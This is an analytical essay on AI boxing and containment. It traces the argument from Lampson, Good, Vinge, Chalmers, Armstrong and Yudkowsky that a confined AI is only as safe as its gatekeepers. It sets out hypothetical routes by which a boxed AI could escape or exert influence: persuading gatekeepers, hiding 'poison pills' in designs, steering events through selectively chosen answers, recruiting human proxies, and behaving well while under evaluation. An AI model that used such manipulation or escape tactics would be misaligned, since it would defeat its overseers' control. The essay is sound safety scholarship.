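# Can a boxed AI be talked to safely? The argument that containment depends on fallible people

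## The box, the channel and the gatekeeper

AI boxing is a proposed way of using a powerful artificial intelligence without having to trust it. The operators run the AI on isolated hardware or software, so that it can affect the outside world only through the channels they allow. A channel is any path by which information passes between the AI and the outside. In the usual picture, the only channel is a text terminal where a person types questions and reads the answers. If that person can also release the AI, they are its gatekeeper. Releasing the AI means giving it more access to the world than the box allows. A gatekeeper can do this knowingly, by plugging in a network cable, or unknowingly, by running a program the AI wrote that does more than it seems to.

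The proposal best suits an oracle AI, one built only to answer questions, because a box does little to limit that work. Most writers on boxing have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its answers could be very valuable, but its makers might not know what it would do if it were free.

The standard objection is that somebody has to read the AI's answers. Even if the box has no technical flaws, a persuasive enough AI can fool the reader or win them over, and the reader can let it out. On this view, the box is only as reliable as the people who deal with the AI. The parts of this objection are older than any AI it could apply to, and the first comes from ordinary computer security.

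### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, asked how a customer can safely give confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else. He saw two ways such a program could harm the customer. It may do its job badly, in which case the wrong results are at least evidence for a complaint. Or it may leak the data to its owner, usually without the customer ever knowing. The confinement problem is to run any program so that it can pass information only to its caller, the program that requested the work.

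The program can leak data crudely by writing it into a file that its owner collects later, or by remembering it until the owner next calls the program. Lampson grouped these leaks under storage and thought an operating system could block them once its designers had found every kind of storage it contains. Two other kinds of channel were harder to block.

Legitimate channels are those the program needs to do its work. Lampson's example is the bill. The program's owner must receive a copy, and the program can encode the customer's data in the figures. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it requires much stronger measures.

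A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. For example, one program can send a message by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine can read it by measuring how the system speeds up and slows down. The signal is noisy, but codes from information theory can still get the message through, though more slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

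The obvious cure is total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed masking, in which the caller decides in advance everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. This is reasonable for the bill, since a customer with a price list can work out what they owe. For the covert channels, the operating system has to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity until its visible behavior matches the caller's specification. Where that takes too many resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may settle for limiting how much information the channel can carry. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that an operator can close the storage and legitimate channels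 with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later applied this scheme to AI. In *The AI containment problem*, he treats the text terminal as a boxed AI's legitimate channel. His example of a covert channel is the processor's cooling fan, which an AI with control over it could switch on and off to send Morse code.

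Lampson's problem transfers usefully to a boxed AI, but the two cases differ in two ways. First, Lampson's program has an accomplice, its owner, who is waiting outside, knows the code and wants the data. A boxed AI starts without one. Sending Morse code with a fan achieves nothing unless someone willing to act on it is listening, so the AI would first have to win that person over, most naturally through the terminal. Second, a perfect solution to Lampson's problem blocks every path "except its caller", because the caller wanted the program to run. With a boxed AI, the caller is the person the box is supposed to protect. Masking does not help either, because although a customer can calculate a bill before it arrives, someone who could calculate the AI's answer beforehand would have no reason to ask.

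### Good, Drexler and Vinge

Some years before Lampson's note, the British statistician I. J. Good had treated a machine's own advice as central to controlling it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

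Good's proviso is circular, because he expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Its instructions are worth having only if it is docile, in which case control is not much of a problem. No one should follow a machine's instructions for controlling it if it is not docile, and the text on the screen may not show whether it is.

By 1970 Good was less comfortable with this. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, reprints his answer to people who thought being ready to cut the power was enough. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and recommend paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. In the early steps the machine only gives advice, and each recommendation might look sensible to the manager who accepts it.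 Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the case for the box in 1986. He expected superhuman machines and thought them dangerous, but he argued that people could confine them, physically or by rules, and then examine their results and use them safely. His argument emphasizes the results, and engineers can take their time inspecting a design for an engine or a drug, whatever produced it. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) was still looking for safe ways to gain access to superintelligent problem-solving.

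The best-known reply came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described Drexler's plan as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, over years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set them free.

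At that ratio, the prisoner gets a year of thought in about half a minute of its masters' time, and ten years in a little over five minutes. It could spend a decade on its next sentence while a jailer makes coffee. Vinge called a mind that is human in quality but much faster "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity, which also differs in quality, would be profoundly different.

The picture makes the prisoner's position look better than it is in one respect, because thinking faster does not make the masters answer faster. If one of them takes a minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits nearly two years for it. The prisoner has plenty of time to plan but very little evidence about the people those plans involve, and the thought experiment relies on the assumption that thought can make up for missing evidence. Vinge himself noted that speed has limits, suggesting that a dog's mind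 running at enormous speed might go through a thousand years of dog life without arriving at one human insight.

In a later version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) changes the prisoner's "helpful advice" to "a way to escape", which could be a tunnel. In the original, the masters receive the advice through the channel they provided and carry it out themselves, presumably because it is helpful, so only the original wording describes a problem for a box with perfect walls.

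### The argument step by step

Put together, these pieces make an argument in five steps.

1. An AI built for use must affect people, at least through what they observe of it.
2. Its most valuable effects come through information that someone takes in and acts on.
3. That person, or someone they can influence, is able to widen the AI's access to the world.
4. A clever speaker can mislead or persuade people, and a capable enough AI can find out how.
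5. So the box is no safer than the people who deal with the AI.

The first step is nearly true by definition, because an AI that nobody ever observes is of no use to anyone. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended this step most fully. The second step follows from what a box is. Once the operators have taken away robots, bank accounts and network connections, the AI can only provide information, which has effects when people act on it.

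The third step is a different kind of claim because it describes how operators set up the containment, which they could do differently. A gatekeeper can by definition release the AI, but someone who reads its answers may not be a gatekeeper, so the step also has to include people whom the reader can influence. For example, a junior analyst with no authority over the box can still write a memo to someone who has that authority.

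Most of the dispute is over the fourth step, which makes two claims. Hardly anyone denies the first, that some people can be fooled or persuaded some of the time. The second is a prediction that a capable enough AI could discover how to do this to the particular people it talks to, through the particular channel it has. Vinge offered an analogy in support of the prediction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later tried to support it with role-playing games in which he played the AI.

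### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 5 puts an upper limit on the box's safety, set by human reliability, without estimating how reliable people are. The limit still matters in practice. Suppose the hardware never fails and a gatekeeper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake that releases the AI in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in a thousand of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Spending more on hardware would not change that figure, because the example already assumes the hardware never fails.

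Real conversations would not be independent, so assuming that they are could overstate or understate the risk. An AI that remembers its failed attempts can improve on them, which is a reason to adopt Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. But a gatekeeper who has firmly resolved never to open the box may be no more likely to open it in the thousandth conversation than in the first.

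The five steps do not show that a superintelligence that wants to leave will leave, though people often draw that conclusion. It needs two further claims. The first is that, for nearly any gatekeeper, some series of messages fits through the channel and ends in release. The second is that the AI can find that series from what it knows about the gatekeeper, with few chances to try again after a mistake. The first claim becomes less plausible as the channel gets narrower, and the second as the AI knows less about the gatekeeper. Vinge plainly believed the stronger conclusion and wrote that there was "little doubt" about the prisoner's escape, but he gave no argument for either claim.

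If only the weak conclusion holds, choosing and training gatekeepers well, and limiting what reaches them, provides real safety. If the strong one holds, these measures at most delay the harm, though that may still be worthwhile. Yampolskiy thinks it unlikely that anyone can confine a superintelligence securely for long. He still proposed a confinement protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), because it might delay the harm while people continue to benefit from the machine.

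### What the AI would have to want

Both conclusions depend on a premise that the five steps leave out. The gatekeeper's weakness matters only if the AI may want something its makers do not, and if release would help the AI get it. Here, an AI wants a result if its training has left it tending to pick outputs that lead to that result, whether or not it has feelings about its situation. More access to the world would make a great many results easier to reach, so the AI's aim could be an ordinary one.

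If the AI's aims match those of its makers, a gatekeeper who lets it out has broken a rule but may have done no damage. Good saw in 1959 that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". Makers who were sure they had done this would not bother with a box. Makers use a box because they are unsure, and the argument requires only that the AI might have a hostile aim. Lampson's customer is also unsure. He has no evidence that the program is dishonest, but he cannot tell, so he wants a method that works for any program.

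The remaining danger therefore depends on how likely the AI is to have bad aims and, if it does, how likely people are to let it out. Vinge's thought experiment is about the second probability. He takes bad aims for granted by making the prisoner a human being, who readers will assume wants to leave the house. A prisoner who didn't want to leave could think for ten thousand years and still send out only good advice.

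## Why somebody has to observe or talk to the AI

The argument's first two steps are that an AI is useful only if it affects people, and that a boxed AI can affect them only through information. They don't specify how much contact this requires. In a conversation, people send messages into the box and read what comes back, so the AI can adapt each answer to their last reply. In one-way observation, people read the AI's output or watch its behavior but send nothing in. In a measurement, a device reduces the output to a result in a form the operators chose beforehand, such as a score or a yes or no, and nobody looks at the rest.

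### What people need the contact for

The obvious reason to observe or talk to the AI is to get the benefit its makers built it to provide. How much contact this takes depends on the job. Someone who wants advice about a failing business will probably have to go back and forth with the AI, because its first answer will rest on wrong guesses about the business. A chemist can read the formula for a new drug without replying. If a machine can check the answer, as with some mathematics, people may only need to see the result of the check.

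Developers also need contact to find and correct the AI's faults. Much of this work takes only measurement, because a program can score the AI's outputs and adjust the AI accordingly. To work out how far this can go, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a very capable oracle that prefers release to everything else and can give at least one answer that would get it released. If the operators always shut the oracle down before anyone reads its answer, it has no motive to give an answer that would get it released. But it has no motive to give a good answer either, which makes it "totally useless".

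One proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated judge later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays unread and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. Only unread answers can be rewarded, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram of what affects what. In the diagram, the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

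Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because publishing a prediction changed the profit. Under the rules of the experiment, a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 once the network publicly predicts 6. The network could therefore be trained without anyone reading its predictions, but they were useful only when someone read them, and less useful where reading them changed the outcome. The scheme also works only for questions that the judge can settle. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, the operators must test the treatment whenever the answer stays unread. No comparable device can score an AI's aims, so developers who want to correct them have to observe its behavior.

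Operators who haven't ruled out releasing the AI also need contact with it to decide whether to do so. One-way observation can give them much of the evidence they need about how it behaves. Conversation would give them more, but it would also let the AI influence the person making the decision.

### Chalmers's simulated world

Chalmers's 2010 proposal was mainly about deciding whether to release an AI. He reasoned that even people who had designed an AI to be benign would want to verify this before giving it free access to our world. An AI with a robot body might compete with humans for space and energy, or hurt them. He suggested creating the first AIs in a virtual world, where they could do as they liked without acting directly on ours, and where people could study them in many different environments.

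He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", "singularity" being a common name for Good's intelligence explosion. The designers would write the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it could open a way out. He contrasted this with the film *The Matrix*, in which a character leaves a simulated world by taking a red pill. In principle, AIs inside the leakproof world could design cleverer AIs over many cycles, up to superintelligence, before anyone decided whether to give them access to our world.

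Chalmers added that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". If anyone observes the simulation, information has leaked out and affected our world. A simulation that nobody observes may be leakproof, but it is no use to anyone.

"Leak" is a broad word that covers even harmless observation, such as starlight reaching a telescope. Observation becomes dangerous when the observers can do something the AI wants and the AI knows enough about them to get them to do it through its behavior.

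Chalmers thought both conditions would hold. The creators of the virtual world would presumably keep some means of giving its inhabitants more access, such as an internet connection or robot bodies, and many of the AI's benefits might depend on that access. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out which messages would persuade the creators to grant this access. Even without conversation, an AI that had read human texts could model its observers and act inside its own world in ways that would lead them to let it out. For example, it might behave well for as long as it thought someone was deciding whether to release it.

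### Keeping information out of the box

Chalmers concluded that people would also have to stop information from leaking in, by not communicating with the AIs or giving them access to information about humans. Lampson's customer gives the program confidential data and tries to keep it from passing the data on, whereas Chalmers's AIs must never receive the confidential data, which is everything about us.

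An AI in a simulated world could still learn about the people who designed it from the world's design, so Chalmers advised keeping quirks and other signs of design to a minimum. He feared that a superintelligence might find hints its designers had missed, or plan an escape merely because designers might exist. The second danger seems much smaller, because an AI with no evidence about its designers would have to guess what they liked, and a wrong guess could just as easily keep it inside.

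Correcting the AIs causes a leak that is harder to stop. Chalmers proposed shaping the values of learned or evolved AIs by rewarding or selecting certain kinds of action. Each time the operators do this, information about what they want enters the simulation. If they keep the AIs that look benign and discard the rest, over many rounds they will accumulate AIs that look benign to them, including some that aren't. This can happen even if no AI in the simulation knows that people exist.

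In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom objected that anyone who wants to ask an AI about human affairs has to tell it about humans, which defeats the purpose of the simulation. A request for a cancer treatment makes little sense to an AI that knows nothing about human bodies or why people want to go on living. People can keep an AI ignorant of humans while they only examine it, but not if they want it to answer questions about medicine or politics.

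Present language models have never lacked information about human psychology, because developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. A model that can continue a negotiation or a letter of apology has learned a good deal about how people respond to one another. Chalmers wrote that a superintelligence with access to human texts could "easily" model our psychology, and language models begin with that access. The collection very probably includes discussions of AI boxing too. Disconnecting the finished model from the network removes none of this information. The model may still have no information about its particular gatekeeper, but it would start to gain some in conversation. A developer could withhold more of this information by training an AI only on formal mathematics, say, but that AI could then help only with formal mathematics.

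### Why Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds

Chalmers thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence to a virtual world. He recommended virtual worlds for earlier systems, at about human level or somewhat above, which would be less able to find a way out. He thought that with no red pills and no communication, people could reasonably expect at least an initial period of observing these systems without giving them control over our world. He judged this almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

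Simulating something like a whole physical world would take enormous computing power. Chalmers saw this as an advantage because it would limit any intelligence explosion inside the simulation and give people time to examine the early systems. A design that needs less computing power uses a simple physics and runs the AIs' minds as separate programs. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would then presumably find no brain, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and matter are separate. They would also find it harder to reach their own workings and improve them.

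If the AIs turned out badly, people could leave them in isolation or slow the simulation down. Chalmers was reluctant to switch it off, because that would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious. If they turned out well, people could start with limited communication and later give them bodies in our world and access to their own code. On this plan, nobody talks to an AI until there is some evidence that it is benign. But all the evidence comes from a world without humans, and an AI that treats its simulated neighbors well might not treat us the same way.

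### Replies to Chalmers

Chalmers first presented these ideas in a 2009 talk, and the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) contains several early objections. One is that intelligence would evolve faster in contact with people and the real world, which Chalmers could accept because he wanted the process to go slowly. A more serious objection is that an intelligence that evolved without us might be so alien that we could hardly interact with it. Observers who can't make sense of an AI's behavior can't use it to judge whether the AI is benign. The post also warns that such an AI would probably see us as jailers and resent us. This assumes that the AI would feel something like human resentment, which it might not, but if it did, the trouble would begin when people first made contact with it.

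Yampolskiy wrote his confinement protocol as an attempt to formalize and address Chalmers's problem. It was one of 26 commentaries on the article that Chalmers answered together in 2012 in *The Singularity*. Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis but doubted his view that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. He wrote that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. If release is an option, people have to decide whether the AI is safe to release, and they need to observe it to do that.

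Chalmers touched on the argument about leaks in his reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz had suggested that we are probably living in a simulation and that our creators will probably destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations probably run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might run millions of them at once, as if overnight, and gather statistics at the end. He thought such simulations might pose little danger to their creators, because the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes.

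The difference between observation and measurement qualifies the earlier claim that a leakproof simulation would be pointless. A simulation that nobody observes is still useful if its makers only want a statistic. But a statistic would not be enough to decide whether to release the AI, because the makers would have to know in advance which statistic separates a benign AI from one that only behaves well.

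Other commentators doubted that AI would capture everything that matters in human intelligence. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed embodiment and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers answered that designers could build these in, for example by simulating a brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. But simulating our culture in a leakproof world would teach the AI about us. If the AIs developed their own culture instead, they would stay ignorant of us, but people would find them harder to understand.

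### Safe but useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point without any simulation in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* They observe that developers could seal the computers deep inside concrete and keep everybody away, but the AI would then be "safe but useless", unable to harm anyone or to cure cancer. They argue that once developers let the AI affect the world so that they can use it, they lose the safety. This does not depend on the AI manipulating a paranoid gatekeeper, they add, since a person who faithfully builds an invention she does not understand is already acting for the AI. They also find the idea of a box rather quaint now that companies are connecting their AIs to the internet.

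The point about concrete is hard to dispute. The claim about losing the safety is much stronger, because it treats every useful amount of influence as too much. Yudkowsky's earlier *Safe but useless* (2016) is more careful about degrees. It compares a restricted AI to safety scissors. Scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage if someone works at it. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safer, but they no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that doesn't justify the design unless somebody can name a very useful thing to do by cutting clay.

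Yudkowsky described an oracle that can report only that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory, and only after a proof checker has confirmed it. A single yes-or-no bit leaves the box, at some particular time. He thought this was probably completely safe, but complained that nobody knew how to save the world by sometimes learning for certain that a theorem is provable. He suggested a rock as a mathematical model of an agent with maximum safety and minimum usefulness.

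The dilemma depends heavily on what counts as useful. Yudkowsky's standard, saving the world, is very high. He has in mind a single achievement large enough to stop other people from building a dangerous superintelligence. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes that a boxed AI could safely solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs, and that this might meet his standard. If "useful" means only that people would pay for the result or be glad to have it, many restricted AIs would qualify, and there are many levels of access between being sealed in concrete and being connected to the open internet.

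### How much conversation use requires

Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Soares all show that people cannot use an AI without letting it influence them somehow, but they do not show that anyone must hold an open-ended conversation with it. The difference matters because an AI in conversation can learn what a person cares about and change its approach when one fails. If the AI instead writes a document that someone reads once, it gets a single attempt and never learns whether it worked. If people only take a measurement, the AI can at most choose among the results the device allows.

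Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of how much people can get from an AI without conversing with it, although the systems involved were not boxed. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's account that there were 372 results and that a single AI agent produced almost every one from a single prompt. Somebody had to choose the problems, and mathematicians who want to use the results have to read them, but most of the results required no back-and-forth with the model.

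Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, on November 20. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the magazine *Quanta* contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with the months of repeated, expert-guided work he did using Anthropic's model Claude. Once the proof existed, nobody had to talk to Claude or even read the proof to learn that it was right, because the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all 17 million lines by machine.

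Understanding the proof takes more contact than that. A day after the release, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein posted a draft guide for human readers. The next day's version ran to 265 pages and still left the main inequality unproved. Rubinstein notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he wrote the guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems.

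## How a conversation could lead to release or harm

A boxed AI could do harm by talking its gatekeeper into opening the box, which is the case people usually imagine. Conversation could also do harm in three other ways: the gatekeeper may carry out the AI's instructions without understanding their effects, the AI's answers may steer events while it stays in the box, or the AI may influence somebody other than the gatekeeper. "I would just say no" is a good answer to a request for release, but the AI doesn't have to make that request to the gatekeeper in any of these three cases.

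### Persuading the gatekeeper to open the box

A gatekeeper might knowingly open the box because of an offer, a threat, a moral appeal or an argument. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, emphasizes offers. An advanced oracle can "literally offer us the world". An unselfish gatekeeper is no safer than a greedy one, because the AI can offer her an end to poverty, war and disease. The AI could also guess each person's weaknesses and find the argument that makes release look both moral and profitable.

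Such offers are hard to make credible because the AI can deliver very little of what it promises until it is released. The gatekeeper would have to trust the AI, which is boxed because nobody knows whether it can be trusted. It could earn some trust from inside the box by supplying a real cure before asking for anything, but a hostile AI would have the same reason to do so. Threats are also hard to make credible, because the AI cannot carry them out unless somebody releases it. They should worry only a gatekeeper who already expects that to happen.

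Moral appeals and arguments don't depend on the AI keeping a promise. If the AI tells the gatekeeper that a rival laboratory is about to release something worse, the claim may be true, and she may be able to confirm it herself.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the gatekeeper to the bearer of Tolkien's Ring, which tempts each person with something that person wants. The Ring shows the gardener Sam a whole country turned into a garden. Sam suspects a trick, and he wants only a small garden, which he can have without the Ring. The post recommends gatekeepers with a simple morality who rarely change their beliefs when they meet a new argument, perhaps prison guards or spies, and advises against using AI safety researchers. A novel is not evidence about real people, but the advice about desires makes sense without it, because an offer has little effect on someone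 who doesn't want what only the AI can give.

### Carrying out instructions nobody understands

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its makers hope to get miraculous new technology. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand to build what no human could have built alone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can then act in the physical world through her.

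Suppose Alice asks for a cheap machine that makes vaccines. The AI sends a design, she builds it, and her tests show that it makes good vaccine. But the design also includes a hidden function that she had no reason to test for. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls such additions "poison pills". The addition might release the AI by making the machine's control software open a connection to the box, or it might do harm while the AI stays inside. Either could happen even though Alice never considered letting the AI out and would have refused if it had asked.

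*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture persuasion as a salesman's pitch, because trusting the AI will look entirely in your interest. On this account, the outcome depends on whether you notice that something is wrong and care enough to investigate. Alice has strong reasons not to investigate, since each time she rejects a design because of a vague suspicion, she probably gives up a machine that would have worked.

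How much danger Alice is in depends on how well she can check what she builds. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would have about as much luck verifying a superintelligence's invention as understanding a machine from an advanced alien race that had a powerful incentive to trick them. That is too pessimistic for some inventions. People could rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood it, because mathematicians can state exactly what the proof must establish and a program can check every step. Nobody can state as exactly what it means for a drug to cure a disease and do nothing else we would mind. A clinical trial shows only what a drug does to its participants while the trial lasts, and a hostile designer could choose an effect that appears later.

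Questioning the AI about its own design is a poor substitute for an independent check. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at the firm BCG who tried to validate answers from GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, while solving a problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 was pursuing a plan, and later models may behave differently. But the consultants questioned the model as a careful Alice would, and it mostly responded with more persuasion. Walsh advises people to validate answers outside the chat.

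### Steering events from inside the box

An AI can also affect the world through accurate answers that contain no hidden instructions. Suppose a government asks it to rank ten sound research proposals. Several rankings may be defensible, and the AI can choose the one most likely to lead to faster computers or weaker supervision of AI. An expert who checks the ranking will find nothing false.

Predictions give the AI a similar choice. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, publishing a prediction of a company's profit changed the profit. If several predictions would each come true once people read them, a rule that rewards accuracy does not determine which one the AI should give, so the AI can choose the one that leads to the outcome it prefers and still be right every time.

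An AI's answer can have serious effects even if the AI doesn't manipulate the person reading it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites news reports from 2025 that an AI had plausibly determined the tariffs the United States was imposing on different countries. The math made little sense, but four of the most popular models recommended it when people asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied the reports, and they may be wrong. If they are right, a single exchange with a chatbot affected trade with most of the world, without anyone having to give the chatbot new access.

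*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that people might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that they dare not turn it off, whatever it does. The AI would still be in its box, but its operators could no longer act on anything they learned about it. This could happen even if the oracle only gave useful answers. For example, a hospital system that has used an oracle's diagnoses for ten years may no longer employ enough people who can work without them.

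### Reaching people other than the gatekeeper

The gatekeeper is rarely the only person an AI's words reach. Others read her reports, colleagues read the transcripts, and her employer may want to talk to the AI directly. Any of these people might be easier to influence than she is, and some can give her orders. A gatekeeper who would refuse every request from the AI may still open the box if the head of the company tells her to.

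*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI seeking power could work through a "portfolio of human proxies", helping several ambitious people at once and then concentrating on those who make progress. The heads of AI companies would be the first targets because they tend to expect good results from AI, favor what they helped create, and control software that many people use. A commenter on the post describes a less dramatic version, in which a likable but not especially clever AI attracts a few talented people who come to trust one another through it. They might then work to improve its capabilities or discredit its critics without being asked.

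Most of this assumes that the AI talks to large numbers of people, as commercial chatbots do. A boxed AI with only one reader would have to recruit its proxies through that reader. Operators can make this harder by restricting who sees the transcripts, but an AI is much less useful to them if its advice never reaches anyone in authority.

### How human weaknesses combine

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that the people around an oracle are themselves a source of danger, because error, ambition, rivalry and haste reinforce one another. A laboratory that believes a competitor is close behind may shorten its checks, and tired people working to a deadline make more mistakes. The prospect of controlling the first superintelligence could attract ambitious people, who have the most to lose if a rival gets there first and are the least likely to report a mistake that would delay the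 project.

A hostile AI would only have to notice which of these weaknesses already existed. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that it could exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses more skillfully than any human. A gatekeeper who is quite safe in an ordinary week may therefore be much less safe in the week when a competitor announces a breakthrough. Testing her in calm conditions would give too favorable a result.

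### What "eventually" means

People often say that a gatekeeper will let the AI out eventually. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each conversation carries a chance p of release, the box stays shut through one conversation with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, it stays shut through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one release is therefore

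1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives the 63 percent mentioned earlier. At twenty conversations a day, the operators would reach 1,000 conversations in fifty days. For any fixed p above zero, the chance approaches certainty as n grows.

To keep the total risk over a thousand conversations down to 1 percent, the chance of failure in each conversation, p, would have to be about one in a hundred thousand. Rehearsals would be a very hard way to confirm that a gatekeeper is this reliable. By a standard rule of thumb, an experimenter needs about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, which here means about 300,000 rehearsals.

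The chance of release in each conversation, p, can change over time. Suppose p starts at 0.001 and halves every hundred conversations as gatekeepers learn the AI's tricks. The total chance of release then never rises above about 18 percent, even if the conversations go on forever. If p instead doubles every hundred conversations because the AI is learning faster than the gatekeepers, the total chance reaches about 78 percent after 400 conversations, compared with 33 percent if p stays constant.

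*Slightly super persuasion will do* reports a debate in which one side held that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits, and that society pushes back. The other side argued that an AI could wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did through years of failure until war created one. For a boxed AI, which side is right depends partly on the operators, who can erase the AI's memory after each conversation while the gatekeepers keep their notes. However, the gatekeepers can learn only from attempts they recognize.

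Lenin could also fail in public and try again, which a boxed AI might not be able to do. Suppose each conversation has a 0.1 percent chance of ending in release and a 5 percent chance that the operators catch the AI trying and shut it down for good. Then the chance that it ever gets out is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2 percent, however many conversations the operators had planned. This assumes that they would shut it down. A company that had spent billions on the AI might decide to retrain it instead.

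Finally, p may be zero for some people. Suppose nine of ten gatekeepers would never open the box, and the tenth has a 1 percent chance of opening it in any conversation. The average is still 0.001. If the operators pick one of the ten at random to handle all thousand conversations, the chance of release is about 10 percent, because release is almost certain if they pick the tenth and impossible otherwise. If all ten share the conversations equally, the tenth has a hundred and the chance is about 63 percent. Adding gatekeepers raises the risk when any one of them can open the box, though requiring several to agree would lower it.

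*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* offers prison guards as evidence that some people could resist a boxed AI's persuasion, since guards don't seem to release prisoners very often, even prisoners more intelligent than they are. A commenter objects that most prisoners can offer or threaten very little, and that a guard who lets one go will almost certainly get caught. Another replies that a gatekeeper who released an AI might face arrest too. The comparison suggests that ordinary people can resist ordinary persuasion for years when refusing is their job. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can design medicines. It also can't show whether the chance of release in each conversation is zero or just very small, and a very small chance adds up over enough conversations.

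The formula works best when the gatekeeper knowingly releases the AI, because the release happens at a definite moment. An AI that steers research policy over several years may cause harm that nobody can trace to a single conversation, so there is no obvious p to estimate.

### Whether intelligence brings unlimited persuasive power

None of this establishes how persuasive an AI could become. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best published case for doubting that an AI could become far more persuasive than humans. They accept that AI will vastly outperform people at some tasks, such as chess. At others, they argue, chance affects the outcome so much that much of the error can't be eliminated, and humans already perform close to the best possible level. They put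 persuasion in this second group, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

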